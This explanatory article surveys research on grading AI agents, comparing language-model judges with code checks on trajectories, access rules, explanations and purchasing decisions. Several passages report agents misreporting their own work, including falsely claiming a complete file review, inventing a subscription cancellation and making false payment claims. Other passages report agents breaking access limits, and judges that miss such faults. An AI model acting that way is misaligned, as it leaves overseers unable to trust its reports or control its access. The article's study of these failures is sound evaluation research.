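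But GPT-5.5 is a language model too, so it may make the same mistakes as the judges, and nobody has measured its accuracy on these patches. It had also seen the developers' solution, which could bias it against a correct patch that solves the problem differently. When it disputes a patch that passed the tests, the tests may have missed a bug, or GPT-5.5 may have reported one that doesn't exist. Li therefore doesn't treat its verdicts as definitive, and says that settling these disputes would take stronger tests or an independent engineer. He has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers who won't see the earlier verdicts, but neither has yet supplied any labels.

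### How to settle a disagreement

The steps below put the cheaper work first. They draw on methods from these studies, though none of the studies tested the whole sequence.

The first step is to replay the agent's recorded actions, rather than run the agent again, and apply the check to the result. Sun and colleagues replayed the recorded commands of all 445 runs in their study inside the benchmark's official software environment, which let them inspect final states that were missing from the original records. If the replayed grade differs from the recorded one, the developer should find out why before concluding that the judge is wrong.

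Next, the developer writes down what the task asked for, what the judge's instructions require and what the code tests, then looks for a requirement that appears in only one or two of the three. On tau-bench, this would have revealed the rule about tool calls and replies. On the diagram problem, it would have revealed a function name that appears in the tests but not in the description.

The next step is to test the check on a run known to be good and a run known to be bad. Obvious examples can fail to reveal faults. SWE-bench's tests pass the developers' own patch and fail the unrepaired code, yet many are faulty. A good run is more useful if it solves the task differently from the developers, such as with a patch that gives the new function another name. A bad run is more useful if it nearly succeeds or exploits a likely gap in the check, such as an agent that does nothing or a program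 that handles only the test's own inputs.

Sediqin and colleagues tested their detector for copied and invented answers by planting the correct answer in runs that the detector had previously cleared. It caught 36 of 38 when the planted answer had no visible source, but only two of 45 when the agent's code had written the answer out. The developer can give the judge the same good and bad runs to check whether it fails a correct one or passes an idle one.

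If the cause is still unclear, a person who has seen neither verdict should review the task, the rules, the record of the run and the final state. Two reviewers are better than one. If they disagree and each can point to wording that supports their reading, the task is ambiguous, and the developer should rewrite it or drop it from the comparison.

The reviewers should also receive some runs on which the judge and the check agreed, because a developer who reviews only the disagreements will never find the runs that both graders got wrong. Li included 139 patches on which the graders agreed, and GPT-5.5 disputed four of them.

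## Does a convincing explanation show that the action was right?

Agents usually explain what they did, and a judge that reads the explanation may treat it as evidence about the action. Suppose the customer with the kettle asks for a refund and the agent refuses, writing that no receipt is attached and that the company will pay once the customer sends one.

We can ask four separate questions about this message. Are the stated facts true? Did they cause the decision? Did the agent consult the evidence, and was it allowed to? Does acting on the message give the promised result? In each invented case below, the answer to exactly one of these questions is no.

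| What happened (invented) | Facts true? | Caused the decision? | Evidence consulted and permitted? | Advice works? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the attachment and mistakes a blurry receipt for a photo. The customer sends a clear copy and gets the refund. | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The agent sees that there is no receipt, but refuses because it has used up its refund budget for the day. The customer sends the receipt the next day and gets the refund. | yes | no | yes | yes |
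| The agent assumes there is no receipt without opening the attachments, and happens to be right. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| There is no receipt, but the kettle was also a clearance item, which the company never refunds. The customer sends the receipt and the agent refuses again. | yes | yes | yes | no |

The customer receives the same message in all four cases, so a judge that reads only the message cannot tell the cases apart, however capable the judge is and however well the agent writes.

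### Did the agent look in the right place?

Code can check which documents an agent opened. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) does this in a simulated company with 72 people, nine systems (including Slack, Jira and Salesforce) and 22,530 recorded events. A configuration file specifies who may read what, when each document appeared and where an agent must search before saying that something doesn't exist. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered 96 questions using one tool to search and another to fetch documents.

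Each run receives two scores. The answer score measures whether the answer matches the known truth, and the trajectory score measures whether the agent used valid evidence. The questions fall into three tracks, which weight the two scores differently.

| Track | Sample question | What the agent must do | Answer weight | Trajectory weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Could Morgan have known on 5 March that a client was likely to leave? | Use only documents that Morgan could open and that existed by then | 0.40 | 0.60 |
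| Counterfactual | Would the incident report have come sooner if the problem had been resolved earlier? | Retrieve evidence of both the cause and the effect | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Silence | Did anyone write a report on this incident? | Search the places where a report would be before answering no | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A compliance adjustment then lowers the score of an agent that broke access or time limits:

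score = (answer weight × answer score + trajectory weight × trajectory score) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate of violations across the run's tool calls. An agent with a 25% violation rate keeps 56% of its score, and one with a 50% rate keeps a quarter. Flynt squared the term so that correct answers couldn't make up for frequent violations.

His main example is a Silence question about whether a page involving an employee called Jamie was created in Confluence, the company's internal wiki, on a certain date. The agent said it wasn't, and cited a meeting and another page as evidence. But the page existed, and the agent had never fetched it. Flynt gave the question and the agent's written response to two judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored the response 0.9 and praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date", and ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. The deterministic grader scored it 0.000.

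That zero is only the answer score. The trajectory score was 0.273, and with no violations the combined score was 0.30 × 0 + 0.70 × 0.273 = 0.191. The answer was wrong, and a grader with the answer key could have marked it wrong without looking at the trajectory. The judges had neither the key nor the record of tool calls, so the comparison reflects their missing information as much as how well they judge.

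The evidence is a set of case studies by one author, and the two judges graded only this one response. Flynt is especially concerned about correct answers an agent reaches using forbidden or insufficient evidence, but the agent's answer was wrong in all three of his worked examples. The agent was also weak in general, with an average answer score on Silence questions of 0.359 with the tools and 0.487 without them.

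One of the published scores also doesn't fit the formula. In the Perspective example, the agent read meeting transcripts that an HR employee isn't allowed to open, and the grader counted seven violations. The reported score of 0.230 is 0.60 × the trajectory score of 0.384, with no deduction for the violations.

### Would a judge with the full record have caught it?

Flynt writes that judges cannot detect such failures "by construction". Elsewhere in the paper he says more carefully that a judge reading the trajectory would also need the access policy, the timestamps and the list of places to search. The first claim is clearly right about a judge that sees only the final message. An experiment can test whether it holds for a judge with the full record.

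In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) copied an agent's correct runs on a simulated refund desk and inserted one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply was identical to the reply in the correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so those rates are not evidence that it detected the faults.

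Mohammadi then gave the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, every step of each run and told it to check each step against the written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults and none of 100 correct runs. So a small and fairly old model could detect faults that no judge could have found from the reply alone.

The inserted faults may have been easier to spot than natural ones. When Mohammadi had the same model act as the agent in 60 new runs, a rule check failed 13, and the step-by-step judge flagged only six of those. The judge was also poor at checking the reply against the steps. In one case, the agent replied that it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared anywhere in the run. The judge went through all six steps and passed it with a stated confidence of 0.92.

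Access to the source also matters more than the choice of judge when checking written claims. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the assistant replies that the retrieved passages don't say. Without the passages, a judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three attempts. With them, it identified a price range in one of the passages.

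On a larger set of labelled claims, giving three judges the source raised their Youden index from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59 (converted from Kumar and colleagues' balanced accuracy figures). The weakest judge with the source beat the best judge without it, although their prices differed by a factor of at least 10. The researchers work at a company, Hosho. Most of the numerical predictions they made in advance from their theory failed.

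Access rights are harder to judge than procedure because the deciding fact may not appear in the trajectory. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe an agent that shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer, as the user asked. One of the files, "Team Reference Sheet", is only for HR staff and managers, but neither its name nor anything the tools return shows this. A judge with the whole trajectory and the written policy would still need the file's access label to detect the violation. Wu and Gong didn't test any judges, but their checker, a program with access to such labels, classified 93.0% of runs correctly, against 68.8% for a filter that looked only at content.

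Even when the trajectory contains the facts, a judge can apply a written policy badly. In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) gave two open models full trajectories and policies that required combining several facts, such as a ban on emailing any address the user hadn't mentioned. When the models compared a run that broke the policy with one that didn't, they rated the run that broke it as more suspicious only about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The policy judge in *PROBE* (2026) was far too strict. It missed only four violations, but it reported violations in 159 of 207 cases, and human reviewers disagreed with 121 of those reports.

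A judge may also rely too much on the records it receives. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four judges whether answers cited internet standards that were still in force. The judges received the texts of the old and new standards and, in some tests, a line from a register saying whether the old one was current. When the register was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the register's records of replacements, so it wrongly listed those old standards as current.

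| Judge | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the faulty register |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Gemini had the evidence to catch 23 of the 24 errors, but when given the register, it did little better than code that looks up the same faulty entries. When warned that the register was incomplete, every judge except Gemma caught most of the errors the register had made it miss, but the warning also caused some false alarms.

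"By construction" is therefore too strong for a judge that has the trajectory, the rules and the facts they depend on. These studies don't show how well such a judge would do on Flynt's own questions, because none of them used his access rules. The results suggest that it could catch many of the failures, but a developer would have to measure its error rate.

### Reading the evidence and reporting it correctly

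An agent's own account is poor evidence of what it read. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit. Code counted a file as opened if at least one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. (A judge classified the reports, but it worked from the code's list of unopened files.)

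Agents that wrongly claimed to have done a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

An agent can also read the right record and still make a false statement. In the simulated market of *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents made 137 false claims about payments. In 73% of them, the agent had read a valid payment ledger within the previous simulated day. A check that the agent opened the ledger would have passed those cases. The deterministic check in *AgentLTL* (2026) has a similar limit, because it confirms only that the agent read some file containing some of the words in its answer.

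### Did the stated reason cause the decision?

The trajectory and the access rules don't show why an agent made its decision. One way to find out is to change the stated reason, keep everything else the same and run the agent again. If the decision stays the same, the reason may not have mattered. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) cites several studies in which language models didn't mention things that had influenced their answers, such as hints in the prompt.

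The test can mislead when either of two reasons would be enough for a refusal. Suppose the kettle has no receipt and is also a clearance item. If a researcher adds the receipt and runs the agent again, it still refuses, so the missing receipt looks irrelevant. The clearance label would look irrelevant too if the researcher removed only that.

The same situation can make a true explanation useless to the person who receives it. Arunkumar studies this in experiments where code makes the decision and a language model only explains it, so the causes of the decision are known exactly.

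### A true reason that gives useless advice

In one of Arunkumar's cases, a family with assets above the $100,000 limit applies for public housing in the United States. The family also owns a home it could live in, and either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct regulation. If the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would be refused again because of the home.

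To test an explanation, Arunkumar's program first needs the list of facts that it gives as reasons. It then tries every possible combination of values for those facts, while everything else about the case stays the same, including what the person is asking for. In symbols, let D be the code that makes the decision, x the facts of the case and C the cited facts that the person could change without asking for something else. The explanation passes if there is some set of facts y such that

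D(y) = allow, and y equals x on every fact outside C

In the housing family's case, an explanation that cites only the assets fails, because as long as the family owns the home, the application is refused whatever the assets are worth. An explanation that cites both the assets and the home ownership passes. In general, an explanation must name at least one changeable fact from every set of facts sufficient for the refusal.

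This problem is common in the seven rule systems that Arunkumar tested, which cover software permissions and US benefits. In six of them, when a refusal had two or more independent reasons, no single correct reason was enough in at least 95% of cases. In the seventh, a set of GitHub permissions, the reasons always share a fact, so naming one reason is enough.

The quality of the explanations depended heavily on the model. On refusals with several reasons, Gemma-3-12B named a true reason 88% of the time but passed the check only 23% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 99% of the time. On refusals with four or more independent reasons, the five frontier models averaged only 84%.

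The check applies the rules exactly, but it depends on a language model to list the facts that each explanation cites. On a sample of 200 explanations, lists made by hand led to the same verdict 95% of the time. The check is also generous, because it passes an explanation if at least one change to the cited facts would work, even if the explanation doesn't say which change to make or the fact is one that nobody can change, such as age. Arunkumar also reports a stricter version that excludes such facts. When three smaller models had to tell people exactly what to change, 25% to 34% of their explanations passed, but following the advice as written succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time.

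### What the judge is asked

Arunkumar also gave 2,800 of these explanations to each of three judges, along with the rules and the facts of the case. Each judge rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on whether its reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request approved, and how good it was overall.

He compared the ratings with the exact check using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen explanation that passes the check higher than a randomly chosen one that fails, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

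| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC, "Are the reasons true?" | AUROC, "Would acting on it work?" | AUROC, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The high ratings for true reasons aren't necessarily mistakes, because most of the explanations did name a true reason. They just say very little about whether the advice works. (They were also poor at their own job, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.56 for telling explanations that named a true reason from those that didn't.)

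GPT-6 Luna and Gemma-4-31B did far better when asked about the outcome. Qwen3.8-27B improved only to 0.67, and its overall quality rating was a better guide than its answer to the direct question. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate request, its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89 on the same explanations, so some of the original score came from being asked about the outcome first.

An AUROC of 0.97 means that the judge ranks explanations well. A developer still has to choose which rating counts as a pass, and a badly chosen cut-off could let through a lot of useless advice.

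Mohammadi's refund-desk experiment separates the effect of the question the judge is asked from the effect of the evidence it is shown. The table gives the judge's Youden index, calculated on the 200 faults that left the reply unchanged together with the correct runs they came from.

| | Asked to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only the request and the reply | 0 | about 0 |
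| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Telling the judge to check each step did not help when it couldn't see the steps. When it could see them, it caught every unchecked or incorrect refund, whether it was asked about the reply or told to check each step. The instruction made a difference only for less obvious faults, such as looking up the order twice instead of reading the refund policy. The judge flagged six of 50 such faults when asked about the reply, and all 50 when told to check each step.

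Better instructions don't always make a judge more accurate, even when it has the relevant text. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), judges tried to identify incomplete answers from medical chatbots and were scored against clinicians' verdicts. More detailed rubrics and worked examples changed how strict the judges were, but their AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.66. When a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time.

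*RGDT-Bench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if the justification for a rule-based decision is complete. In one example, a model reaches the right decision but leaves out two of the three conditions it should have considered. According to Arunkumar, judges on this benchmark detected incomplete justifications at close to chance.

The wording of the question can matter a lot, but a developer can't assume that a sensible question will get a reliable answer. All three of Arunkumar's judges gave ratings in the same format, and only the exact check revealed that one was much worse at predicting the outcome.

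That check requires the decision rule in code. A developer who has the code can use it to test the advice directly, or to give the model the reasons before it writes an explanation. When Arunkumar gave three smaller models the full list of reasons for each refusal, their explanations passed about 95% of the time. A judge would be more useful where no such code exists, but the developer would have to assume that it does as well on unchecked cases as it did on checked ones.

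## Do judges prefer economically dominated decisions?

No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by making a judge choose between a well-written case for a dominated decision and a plain case for a better one. Researchers have instead measured how agents overspend, how judges score investment rationales, and how much one sentence can steer a model towards a more expensive product.

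### Three offers for 100 units

Suppose a company needs 100 units of a part by Friday and asks an agent to choose a supplier. The offers below are invented.

| Offer | Price per unit | Total | Arrives | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9.00 | $900 | Thursday | 1% |
| B | $9.60 | $960 | Friday | 2% |
| C | $8.20 | $820 | the next Monday | 1% |

A is cheaper than B, arrives earlier and has fewer defects, so A dominates B. To state this formally, let vᵢ(x) be the value of option x on attribute i, with each attribute written so that higher is better (price becomes minus price, for example). Then x dominates y if

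vᵢ(x) ≥ vᵢ(y) for every i, and vᵢ(x) > vᵢ(y) for at least one i

A doesn't dominate C, because C is cheaper. The deadline rules C out.

Regret compares a choice with the best permitted option on one stated objective. If the objective is to keep the total cost K low, then

regret(y) = K(y) − the lowest K among the permitted options

B's regret is $960 − $900 = $60. A grader that forgot the deadline would compare B with C and report $140.

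Unlike dominance, regret depends on how the company values each attribute. If every defective unit costs the company another $20, B's one extra defect raises its regret to $80, but A still dominates B.

A choice can have regret without being dominated. Suppose offer D costs $8.90 a unit, arrives on Thursday and has 3% defects. If each defect costs $20, D costs $950 in total and A costs $920, so D has a regret of $30. If each defect costs $2, D costs $896 and A costs $902, so D is better. A judge that prefers D may put a lower price on defects than the developer does.

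Risk complicates the comparison further. A supplier that charges $8.50 but has a 10% chance of missing Friday would save $50 compared with A, and whether that is worth the risk depends on the cost of a late delivery. A late delivery wouldn't prove the decision was bad. For risky options, economists use stochastic dominance. X dominates Y if, for every amount z, X is at least as likely as Y to yield z or more, and is more likely to do so for some z.

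*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (2026) discusses experiments by Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) in which people who made decisions one at a time often chose a dominated combination. Suppose a buyer prefers a sure gain of $48 to an even chance of $100, and also prefers an even chance of losing $100 to a sure loss of $50. Together, these choices leave the buyer either $48 up or $52 down. The opposite choices would have left the buyer either $50 up or $50 down, with the same odds. Neither choice is dominated on its own, so a judge that grades them separately would find no fault with either.

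### How a polished memo for B could win

Now suppose two agents each write a memo to the company's purchasing manager. One writes, "Order from A. It is the cheapest offer that arrives by Friday." The other writes a page recommending B, explaining why C's low price doesn't help if the parts arrive late, how B balances cost, timing and quality, and what to do about defective units. Every fact in the second memo is true, but it barely mentions A.

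A judge scores both memos on a rubric with five points for each criterion.

| Criterion (invented scores) | Plain memo for A | Polished memo for B |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4 | 5 |
| Discussion of trade-offs | 2 | 5 |
| Justification | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 14 |

The judge may have applied this rubric correctly. A is better than B on every attribute, so there is no trade-off to discuss. A criterion that rewards discussing trade-offs therefore puts a memo that recommends an obvious choice at a disadvantage.

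If the developer adds a fourth criterion, with five points for picking the best permitted offer, the memo for A rises to 13 but still loses to the memo for B, which has 14. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the right choice a condition for passing, or ask the judge directly which offer the company should accept. Some of Arunkumar's judges did much better when asked about the outcome.

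The judge could also be right to prefer B. Perhaps the company wants a second supplier in case its usual one, A, goes out of business. If that protection is worth more than $60 and the small differences in timing and defects, B is the better choice, and the code is wrong because its author left out an attribute. The developer should add this benefit to the check if it appears in the company's instructions or in a record that the agent read. If it appears only in the memo, the judge has accepted an unsupported claim.

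### When a correct answer costs too much

Agents make wasteful choices that a reader of their answers couldn't detect. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) puts a price on every action in 304 question-answering tasks. A local search costs 18 abstract units, reading a document 22, a wider web search 70 and a deep-research tool 260. A run succeeds only if the answer is correct, the agent consulted the evidence the task requires, and the total cost stays within the budget.

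One task is to identify who introduced a 14th-century system of notation, with a budget of 90 units. A local document contains the answer, John Kukuzelis. A script that searches locally spends 82 units and passes. Another script, which always buys deep research, gives the same correct answer for 364 units and fails. Both scripts have access to the answer key, so they test the scoring, not an agent's skill. If only correctness and cost count, the second script's route is dominated, with a regret of 282 units. A judge that saw only the two answers would have no reason to prefer either.

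A budget catches only some of this waste. Wu and colleagues also ran the 72 tasks of this kind with a budget of 480, high enough for the 364-unit route to pass. At that budget, Gemini 2.5 Pro bought deep research on 19.4% of the tasks, up from 1.4% at the two lower budgets, although cheap evidence was enough for every task.

An overall success rate can also hide a bad policy. In 222 of the tasks, the agent often needs a dearer tool or model, and the other 82 reward saving money or stopping. The script that always buys deep research succeeds on 100% of the first group and 12.2% of the second, which gives it 76.3% overall. Wu and colleagues therefore report the lower of the two group scores:

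Econ = min(Up, Save)

Up is the success rate on the 222 tasks, and Save is the rate on the 82. The script's score falls from 76.3% to 12.2%. The three language-model agents that used the priced tools scored between 3.6% and 7.3%. GPT-5.4 never bought deep research in the main test, even on the 115 tasks that required it, so not all the agents failed by overspending.

The benchmark uses a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, only to decide whether open-ended answers are correct. One human reviewer relabelled 96 responses, half of which the judge had passed. The two agreed on 88, and the judge passed the other eight when the reviewer marked them wrong. The judge's pass rate in this sample was therefore 8.3 points higher than the reviewer's. The gap was 12.5 points for Sonnet's answers and the same for GPT-5.4's. This suggests that the judge was lenient about correctness. It doesn't show whether the judge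 favours wasteful decisions, because code counted the costs and the judge did not assess them.

### Scoring economic choices without a judge

If a researcher builds the simulated business, code can compute the best available decision and compare the agent's decision with it. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, do this for purchasing, scheduling and pricing. In the purchasing task, an agent has 100 attempts to find the best way to spend a budget on equipment. It isn't told how effective each product is and has to learn this from the results. The number of workers that a purchase supports is

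f(z) = the product, over the k categories of equipment, of (Σ eⱼzⱼ)^(1/k)

where zⱼ is the quantity of product j, eⱼ is its effectiveness, and the sum covers the products in one category. The formula rewards balance across categories. Suppose there are two categories, desks and laptops, and every product has an effectiveness of 1. Four desks and four laptops support √(4 × 4) = 4 workers, but seven desks and one laptop support only √(7 × 1) ≈ 2.6.

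The agent's score is the number of workers its best plan supports, divided by the number the optimal plan supports. If the optimal plan supports four workers, the unbalanced purchase scores 66%, so its regret is 34% of the optimum. The agents also write notes about their strategy, but these aren't scored. On the hardest purchasing tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 99.6%.

When two aims conflict, Fish and colleagues report which one the model favours and how consistently, rather than marking either choice as an error. In one test, an agent assigns tasks to workers and has to trade efficiency against equal treatment. They also test the model on a version with a single clear objective, because a model that can't optimise one aim isn't making a meaningful choice between two.

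A user's instructions can settle a trade-off that would otherwise be a matter of taste. In an example from *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a buyer's agent must spend at most $140, get at least 12 months of warranty and, within those limits, put quality first.

| | Price | Quality score | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | $91 | 82 | 24 months |
| Item B | $108 | 96 | 24 months |

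Claude Sonnet 5 bought Item A, which is cheaper than Item B but not as well made, so neither item dominates the other. The user had put quality first, which made A the wrong choice, although the purchase itself went through without a fault. The code grader gave the run 0.714 out of 1, with credit for respecting the limits, relaxing the search filters in the right order and recording both candidates. The run lost the other 0.286 because it didn't follow the quality preference.

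The scoring code uses no language model, but it needs more information than the final state provides. Across ten models, 861 runs on the benchmark's 200 main tasks fell short of full credit. Of these, 99 ended in the same state as a run that earned full credit on the same task.

The code's author also has to decide which alternatives count as available. In another example from the same benchmark, a buyer will pay up to $100 for a grinder, the seller will accept $90 or more, and they settle on $95. The buyer could have paid $90, so its regret measured against perfect information is $5. That number describes the outcome, and it would be unfair to treat it as a mistake by the agent, because neither side knew the other's limit.

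A single total can hide poor decisions even when code computes it. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models ran online shops for a simulated year. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million on average, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraudulent suppliers.

### Judging investments before the returns are known

Code can't compute the best decision when it depends on a future outcome. An investment may take years to pay off, and luck affects the result, so developers may use a language-model judge to assess the reasoning behind the decision. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tests when such a judge's scores are reliable enough to report.

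Four models made 1,000 trading decisions in simulated cryptocurrency portfolios. For each decision, the model received 60 minutes of prices, its current holdings and its limits, then chose its trades and wrote a rationale. Three judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) scored the rationales from 1 to 5 on six criteria, such as position sizing and awareness of constraints.

Chang and colleagues set their rules for publishing before collecting any data. They measured agreement between judges with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A result can support a headline claim if the average kappa is at least 0.4. If the average is between 0.2 and 0.4, they report the result only as a finding about the method, and if it is below 0.2, they make no claim.

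Overall agreement was 0.72, well above the threshold. But agreement on awareness of constraints was only 0.20, so Chang and colleagues made no headline claims about that criterion. They also removed each judge in turn to check whether the ranking of the four models changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed first every time, even without the Claude judge. The order of the other three changed substantially when that judge was removed, and a fourth judge found no clear difference between two of them, so Chang and colleagues did not rank those three.

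They then gave the judges 100 rationales written to test whether style affects the scores.

| Type of rationale | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Long, confident and wrong | 50 | 1.44 |
| Correct, at most 60 tokens, no hedging | 50 | 1.54 |
| Ordinary rationales from the four models | 1,000 | 4.35 |

The wrong rationales scored badly even though they were long and confident, which counts against the idea that polished writing alone can get a bad decision a good score. But the short, correct rationales scored almost as badly, which Chang and colleagues call a severe penalty for brevity.

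Their other figures don't fit that explanation well. Although 84.4% of Gemini's ordinary rationales were also under 60 tokens, its average score was within 0.02 points of those of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3, which rarely or never wrote so briefly. Something other than length probably lowered the short test rationales' scores. For example, they contained no hedging, and one of the six criteria is the handling of uncertainty. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a bias against terse writing from the effect of a rubric that requires broad coverage.

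The experiment also lacks the most relevant comparison. It had no short wrong rationales, and the long wrong ones didn't use the same facts as the short correct ones. A wrong rationale also isn't necessarily an argument for a dominated decision.

A smaller test is closer to the problem with the supplier memos. Claude appeared strongest on awareness of constraints under the original wording. Chang and colleagues then rewrote the criterion so that a top score required explicit arithmetic comparing cash, positions and borrowing with their limits. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 rationales under the new wording, the average fell by 0.42 points and Qwen3 moved ahead of Claude. Chang and colleagues infer that, under the vague wording, rationales had scored well for discussing the limits without any check against them. That is plausible, but it rests on one judge, and they had no code to check which rationales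 had the arithmetic right.

### How much more will a model pay for better wording?

The closest economic experiment tests models as shoppers rather than judges. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two products with the same price, rating and specifications. They added a sentence to one description, then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The final price difference measures how much the sentence is worth to the model.

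Some of the sentences gave the buyer new information, such as "Recommended by audio experts". A more expensive product with that endorsement isn't dominated, because the endorsement may indicate quality. But one test changed only the wording of a fact. One product's description said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", and the other's said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". These mean the same thing, so whichever product costs more is dominated.

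| Model | Price premium offset by the positive wording (headphones) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% |

GPT-4o is sensitive to price. When neither product had an added sentence, it chose the one that cost 10% more only 1% of the time. With the positive wording, it chose the dominated product at least half the time until the premium reached about 22%.

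This shows that wording can lead a model to a dominated choice, but positive wording isn't the same as fluency. Buecheler and colleagues came closer to testing fluency by rewriting one full product description in 12 truthful ways, keeping the facts and sales claims the same. Across these versions, the premium GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. The test used only one pair of products, and GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so current judges may respond differently.

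Models do better when the options are bare numbers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that the tested models uniformly respected stochastic dominance, but adding a dominated option as a third choice shifted their preferences between the other two. A judge with a table of the three suppliers would probably see that A beats B. It may be more likely to miss this when the numbers are scattered through a page of prose, or when it grades the memo for B without seeing one for A. These are inferences, because the models in both studies made choices rather than graded memos.

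### An experiment that would test it

A direct test would vary the decision and the writing separately. For each purchasing problem, a researcher would prepare a plain memo and a polished memo for the dominant offer, and the same for the dominated offer. The judge would then compare the four memos in pairs.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Plain dominant against plain dominated | How often the judge misses the better offer when both memos are plain |
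| Polished dominant against polished dominated | The same, when both memos are polished |
| Polished dominant against plain dominated | Performance when the better offer also has the better memo |
| Plain dominant against polished dominated | Whether polish can outweigh the better offer |

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used much of this design in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* for questions in subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. They created 2,092 pairs of answers, one correct and one with a planted error, and polished both answers in each pair, so their judges never compared a plain correct answer with a polished wrong one. In another version, they padded only the wrong answer to about twice its length, which tests length the way the last row of the table tests polish. The planted errors were factual errors, logical errors, overclaims or omissions, and none concerned an economic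 choice.

All four memos would have to state the same facts. Each would include the same table of offers, and code could confirm that no number had changed. People would need to check for other changes, because a rewrite can easily add a claim such as "B is the more dependable supplier". For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), experts checked that rewritten research ideas kept their scientific substance and differed mainly in presentation. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, since Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to choose whichever product came first.

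The main result would be p, the share of problems on which the polished memo for the dominated offer beats the plain memo for the dominant one. If p is above 50%, the judge usually prefers the worse offer when only that offer's memo is polished. A lower p could still indicate a serious problem. Suppose the dominated offer wins 4% of the time when both memos are plain and 20% when only its memo is polished. The judge still usually picks the better offer, but polish has made it err five times as often.

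With n independent problems, the 95% interval for p is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 400 problems and a rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/400) = 0.049, or about 5 points either way. At 20%, it is about 4 points. The 400 problems have to be different purchasing decisions, because 400 rewrites of the memos about suppliers A and B would give a precise answer about only one decision. Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials but used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, and they warn that their intervals may be too narrow as a result.

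Two more conditions would make the result easier to interpret. In one, the judge would see the chosen offer without any memo. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 judges rejected wrong answers 12.7 points less often when a plain, plausible explanation came with them. Deliberately persuasive explanations had about the same effect, 12.5 points. If purchasing memos work the same way, most of the effect would come from having a memo at all, and comparing plain memos with polished ones would miss it.

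The other is a second plain memo, worded differently but no more polished. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) reports that models often awarded different amounts of money for the same complaint when its wording changed. If swapping one plain memo for another changes the winner as often as polishing does, the changes are due to the judge's instability rather than fluency.

The researcher could also measure the effect of polish in dollars. Suppose both suppliers deliver on Thursday with 1% defects, A charges $9.00 a unit, and B's price starts at $9.00 and rises in steps. If the judge picks the polished memo for B half the time when B charges $9.30, the polish has offset $30 of regret on an order of 100 units.

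## Why can fluent writing raise a judge's score?

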